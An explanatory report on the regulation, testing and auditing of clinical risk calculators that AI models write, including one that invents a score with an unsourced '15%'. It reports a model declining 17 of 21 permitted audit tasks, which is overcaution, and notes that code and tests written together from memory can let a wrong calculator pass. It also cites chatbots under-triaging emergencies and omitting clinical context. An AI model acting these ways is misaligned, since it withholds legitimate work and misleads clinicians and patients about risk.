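Suppose the surgeon wants to use the AI model's complication score when discussing consent in a hospital clinic. The model wrote the score from memory, with points for age, frailty, diabetes and low albumin, and a "high risk (15%)" label.

In Great Britain, the score is probably not a medical device if the page shows the points and the risk bands, since any surgeon can add four numbers. The score would be more likely to count as a device if the page hid the table that links points to percentages. The surgeon should cite the research behind the score but has none. The NHS safety standards would still apply, and a competent safety officer would ask where the 15% came from.

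In the EU the same page is a device, because it predicts an outcome for an individual patient. It could be class IIa, on the argument that it only informs the discussion, or class IIb, because a falsely low risk could lead to an operation that the patient would otherwise have declined, and Rule 11 mentions surgery in class IIb. Either class requires a notified body unless the hospital uses Article 5(5), and both routes require evidence of performance that this score lacks. The surgeon therefore can't lawfully use it on patients in its present state.

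In the United States the score would also be a device, but the surgeon could use it within their own practice without registering it or showing that it works.

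## Which safeguards would catch a bad calculator?

Testing the code takes a few hours and would catch most coding mistakes in a copy of a published score. Wrong risk percentages are much harder to catch, because someone has to compare them with what happened to patients. A small clinic could detect a twofold error in about a year but would need several years for a proper validation.

| Safeguard | Fault it can catch | What it misses | Main cost |
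|---|---|---|---|
| Model uses a tested calculator | Misremembered formula, coding error | Score unsuited to the patients | Building and updating a library |
| Model or page asks for missing inputs | Blank treated as normal | Any fault in the formula | Extra questions |
| Label on an untested score | Users mistaking it for a validated one | The size of the error | Almost nothing |
| Boundary tests and worked cases | Wrong cut-off, unit or constant | Wrong percentages in the original score | A few hours |
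| Audit by an AI model or a script | Odd results for one group of patients | Risks that are wrong for everyone | Time spent on false alarms |
| Named owner and expiry date | Outdated formula | Faults present from the start | A yearly check |
| Silent trial | Wrong percentages, wrong population | How doctors react to the result | Months or years |

### What the AI model can do

When the surgeon asks for a complication risk, a general model should first look for a score that researchers have already tested. If it can call a tested calculator from a library like the one Ocampo Osorio and colleagues used, it avoids most formula and coding errors. But somebody has to maintain the library, and it can't contain a score for an operation that nobody has studied.

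The model can also prompt the user to specify which complications count, within how many days, and which patients the calculator is for. It can write a calculator page that prompts for a missing result whenever that result could change the risk category, as in Vera Zúñiga's score-bounds method.

AI models often answer medical questions without asking for the clinical context they need. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), a clinician reviewed 56 answers from a small model trained on questions about the heart. The clinician flagged only one incorrect fact, but judged that eight answers could cause serious or life-threatening harm if someone acted on them without further clinical input. The most common fault, found in nine answers, was a failure to ask for clinical context. One reviewer and one small model are weak evidence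 about the best current systems. But Goodman and Morgan also think AI is much worse at recognizing when to ask for help than at solving diagnostic problems, as they write in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (2026). They add that companies may have little incentive to build more cautious models unless regulators push them to.

If no published score fits, the model can label its own score as untested and leave out the percentages. The label would correct the most dangerous misunderstanding, that the "15%" came from patients, but the surgeon can delete it or ask for a cleaner page. Chatbots can also give warnings inconsistently. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* summarises a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product for consumers, in which crisis messages appeared in some cases involving suicidal thoughts but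 not others. The product also under-triaged 52% of emergencies in the test.

It makes sense for a model to decline a few requests, such as one for a page that uses an invented score to tell people with chest pain whether they can stay at home. Declining every request for a new score would also block teaching examples and research prototypes, and a determined user could reword the request or try another model.

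There seems to be no published test of how current models respond to requests for a new risk score. Such a test would be inexpensive. Researchers could send each model a hundred requests, half of them for outcomes that already have a good score, and count how many replies suggest the existing score, include a question about the time horizon, disclose that the model's own points are untested, or give a percentage with no source.

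OpenAI has physicians review its models' responses, which can help the models learn to ask better questions but can't establish that a calculated risk of 12% is correct. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 responses, partly to find where an answer misses context or sounds too confident. Doctors also tested 6,924 conversations before ChatGPT for Clinicians launched and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

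### What the AI companies' rules require

The companies' policies leave most of the responsibility with users. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review a medical recommendation before a patient receives it, and requires the user to tell the patient that AI helped produce it. The rule covers interpreting someone's test results to advise on treatment risks, so it would apply to a surgeon who asks Claude for a patient's risk and passes on the answer. This version took effect on 12 November and clarifies the health requirements, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026).

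The policy exempts "applying a fixed rule, formula, or algorithm" if the model exercises no judgment about the individual. Read literally, this exempts a page that calculates CURB-65, which is sensible, but also a page that calculates a score the model invented. The model used its judgment earlier, when it chose the points, and the page only applies the resulting formula.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid building AI tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The surgeon is licensed, so the page probably complies regardless of how its points were chosen. A patient who makes a calculator for personal use isn't advising anyone else, so the ban doesn't seem to apply. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes a similar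 clause in OpenAI's terms as a way to shift liability to users.

OpenAI's terms for healthcare customers resemble the FDA's criteria for software that isn't a device. Its *Service terms* tell users of ChatGPT for Healthcare not to rely primarily on the output for decisions about a patient, and not to analyse medical images or heart tracings with it. Its *Healthcare Addendum* says the company doesn't intend its services to be used as a medical device. *Health Care Without the Hospital*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, notes that the terms for ChatGPT Health also disclaim diagnosis and treatment.

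ChatGPT for Clinicians, which is free for verified clinicians in the United States, searches the medical literature and cites its sources, so it could help the surgeon find an existing score. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, lists uses such as reviewing evidence and drafting referral letters but gives no guidance on risk calculators.

The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) went further, banning developers from using Google's models in clinical practice, for medical advice, or for anything that needs a device regulator's approval. A later summary, ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*, still lists a medical ban. These terms cover Google's developer services, not the ordinary Gemini chatbot.

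None of these policies requires evidence that a calculator's predictions are accurate. They are also hard to enforce. Anthropic monitors its products and can suspend accounts, but a calculator saved as a file runs without contact with the company.

### Tests in the code

A page that copies a published score should name the original study, the version of the score and the date of the last check. These details take a minute to add and let a colleague look for a newer version.

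Boundary tests check the values on either side of each cut-off. For CURB-65, the tester sets every other box to a normal value and enters the following:

| Box | Should add 0 points | Should add 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Urea (mmol/litre) | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| Breaths a minute | 29 | 30 |
| Systolic pressure | 90 | 89 |
| Diastolic pressure | 61 | 60 |
| Age | 64 | 65 |

These ten entries would catch the breathing-rate mistake in the Bugs and Drugs table and the blood pressure mistake in the CFPC handout. Six more tests each leave a different box blank, including the one for confusion. Another 32 invented patients cover every combination of the five criteria (2⁵).

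A person with the original study or guideline open should write down the expected answers for the tests. If the AI model writes both the code and the tests from memory, it can put the same wrong cut-off in both, and the calculator will pass. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI-assisted programming, found that models generate code reliably but are weak at detecting faults.

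The best test for an equation is a worked case from the original paper. One case is rarely enough, because the benchmark program with the wrong kidney constant for men would pass any test on a woman. Many papers don't include a worked case, so the tester has to work out the results for a few patients by hand or with a trusted calculator.

A program can test a calculator without a known answer by generating thousands of fictional patients, changing one fact at a time, and flagging any result that moves in an unexpected direction. This test would have flagged AgentScore's creatinine rule and the UK liver score's mistake about patients with cancer. It also works on a newly invented score, though a clinician has to decide whether each odd result is a mistake.

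For a short score, all this might take an afternoon, and having a second person read the code takes more time. Michels and colleagues cite data from software teams in which time spent on code review rose by 441%, which suggests that AI has moved much of the work from writing code to checking it.

### AI models as auditors

An AI model could also look for faults in a finished calculator. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested this on small neural networks, which combine many weighted sums to make a prediction. They simulated 20,000 patients with bleeding around the brain and trained networks to predict death within a month. In one network's training data, they hid many of the deaths of women farmers over 65, as if those patients had gone home to die and nobody had recorded it. If a network trained on correct data gave one of these women a 30% risk, the faulty network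 would give her about 8%.

The auditors had to find the affected group without being told it existed. The AI models could run calculations on the network. The table shows how closely the reported group matched the true one, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same patients). It also shows any false alarms about a sound network.

| Auditor | Found the group | Overlap | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 of 6 runs | 0.99–1.00 | 1 of 6 runs |
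| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 of 1 | 0.53 | 0 of 1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1 of 1 | 0.52 | 1 of 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 of 1 | 0.05 | 1 of 1 |
| Script that searches all simple groups | 1 of 1 | 0.53 | 0 of 1 |
| Script that uses a decision tree | 0 of 1 | 0.00 | 0 of 1 |

The exhaustive script did as well as the best of the weaker models and took less than a second. Like them, it put the age boundary at 70, while Astra correctly put it at 65. The comparison favours the script, because Liu and Yang designed it knowing what kind of group they had hidden, whereas Astra had to design its own search. For a hospital, an AI auditor is therefore most useful when nobody knows what to look for, and a script is better for repeating a known check on every new version of a calculator.

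Astra did just as well when it had only the network's predictions, not its internal weights. A hospital could therefore audit a commercial calculator without the seller's code, as long as it could run enough invented patients through the calculator.

Astra's repairs were less reliable than its audits. In one test without the calculation tool, Liu and Yang asked Astra to raise the risk for the affected women by a set amount and leave everyone else's unchanged. In all three runs, it raised everyone's risk by half that amount, which would turn a correct 5% into about 10%. A simple script made a better repair in 0.2 seconds.

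The instructions also had a large effect. Without the tool, and with only a one-sentence general instruction, Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, often because the request left something undefined. Liu and Yang then added a paragraph telling it to choose sensible assumptions and continue, and Astra declined none of 24 tasks. Results from a test of whether models decline to invent risk scores could vary just as much with the instructions.

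The main limitation for ad hoc calculators is that these auditors had no data on patient outcomes. They looked for groups whose predictions didn't fit the pattern in the rest of the network. If a calculator halves everyone's predicted risk, no group stands out and the auditors can find nothing wrong.

### The three-tier framework

Ong and colleagues propose that hospitals match their checks to what a tool does:

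| Tier | Kind of tool | Example | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Personal, with no patient data or effect on clinical decisions | Date calculator | The maker's own tests |
| 2 | Administrative, for a team | Scheduling tool | A second person reviews the logic, and a named person maintains the tool |
| 3 | Used by patients, handles identifiable data, or can directly influence clinical decisions | Clinical risk calculator | Formal validation and review by the institution, with professional developers strongly recommended |

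A tool can move up a tier as more people use it. One of their examples, a calendar of eye drops for patients recovering from cataract surgery, began as a hackathon prototype. They place it in tier 2 and plan further checks as it moves towards tier 3, including a study of whether it helps patients take their drops.

The framework is a sensible proposal, but there are no data yet on whether it catches bad tools. It also puts a copy of CURB-65 in the same tier as a score that a chatbot invented, and I think a hospital should treat them differently. For the copy, reviewers could test the code and check that researchers have validated the score on similar patients, which might take a few days. The invented score needs new data from patients.

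Institutional review can also catch faults unrelated to prediction. In *Vibe Coding doesn't democratize software engineering*, Nils Widal retells a Swiss case in which someone used a coding agent to build a patient records system and put it on the open internet. A developer gained full access to every record within thirty minutes. Widal's company sells a healthcare app builder and benefits from such stories, but the risk applies to any calculator that stores patient data. Storing no data avoids this risk, but it also prevents anyone from tracing the patients affected by a mistake.

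Ong and colleagues ask for a named maintainer from tier 2 upwards. Giving each calculator an expiry date would set that person a deadline. The page could show a warning a month before the date, then stop calculating on the date if nobody has rechecked the formula. This would take perhaps an hour a year. It would help with changes such as the removal of race from the kidney equation, but not with a score that was wrong from the start.

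### Silent trials and the wait for 100 outcomes

In a silent trial, the calculator runs alongside normal care, but doctors don't see its results. Its predictions therefore can't harm patients or alter the outcomes being predicted. Staff save each prediction and later compare it with what happened to the patient. The trial uses the inputs the clinic actually records, so it shows how often frailty or albumin is missing. It can't show how doctors would respond to the results.

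The main cost is the wait. For the usual minimum of 100 patients with the outcome, the calculation is:

years needed = 100 / (patients per year × risk of the outcome)

| Setting | Patients a year | Risk | Outcomes a year | Time to 100 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small clinic | 500 | 5% | 25 | 4 years |
| Small clinic, rarer complication | 500 | 1% | 5 | 20 years |
| Ten small clinics together | 5,000 | 5% | 250 | 5 months |

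If the clinic loses touch with a fifth of its patients, the four-year wait becomes five years. A calibration curve, which usually needs 200 outcomes, would take eight years even with complete follow-up. By then, surgery may have changed enough that the early results are out of date. Old records can shorten the wait if they contain all the inputs, but many won't include inputs such as a frailty rating.

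A shorter trial can still catch a large error. Suppose the calculator predicts an average risk of 5% for the clinic's 500 patients, so the clinic expects 25 complications in a year. If the predictions are right, the actual number will usually be between 16 and 34. If the true risk is 10%, the clinic should see about 50 complications and has a 99% chance of seeing more than 34. If the true risk is 7.5%, that chance falls to about 70%.

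A clinic could therefore decide in advance to stop using the calculator after a year if it sees more than 34 complications or fewer than 16. It could then recalibrate the formula's constant, which requires fewer outcomes than estimating a full calibration curve. A count from 16 to 34 would rule out a large error in the average predicted risk but wouldn't show whether the 20% predictions for the sickest patients were right.

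### The case for lighter control

The best argument for lighter control is that some patients have no alternative product. Ong and colleagues describe a "long tail" of clinical needs that are too specialised to attract a company. Suppose a hospital performs a rare operation 20 times a year and one patient in 20 has a serious complication. The hospital would take about 100 years to record 100 complications, so requiring that many would in effect ban the calculator. But AI models also have the least evidence to draw on for rare operations. A page could instead show the complication rate from the largest published series, with its margin of error, without adjusting it for the individual patient. Several hospitals could then pool their results.

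When no tested score exists, a calculator only has to be better than the surgeon's own guess, which nobody has validated either, but the clinic needs evidence that it is. During a silent trial, the surgeon could write down an estimate for each patient, and the clinic could compare both sets of predictions with the outcomes. Until then, the calculator may be worse than the guess. A patient who hears "about one in twenty, I think" knows that it is an opinion, while "4.7%" on a screen looks like a measurement. If the surgeon shares the calculator, its errors can also affect the patients of colleagues who use it.

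The third argument is that strict rules might lead clinicians to keep making calculators without telling anyone. Ong and colleagues call tools used outside the institution's oversight "shadow IT". A ban would be hard to enforce when the software is free and popular. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool* cites OpenAI's claim that clinicians' use of ChatGPT more than doubled in a year. Nobody has measured how many calculators are hidden, but the concern is plausible because a surgeon who expects a year of paperwork has a good reason not to report one.

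Hospitals can make it easy to report a calculator while still requiring evidence before an invented percentage influences care. A form asking for the link, the source of the formula and the owner's name would take five minutes to fill in. The hospital could approve tested copies of published scores within days and offer help with a silent trial for the rest. With the owner's name on file, it would also know whom to contact when someone finds a mistake.
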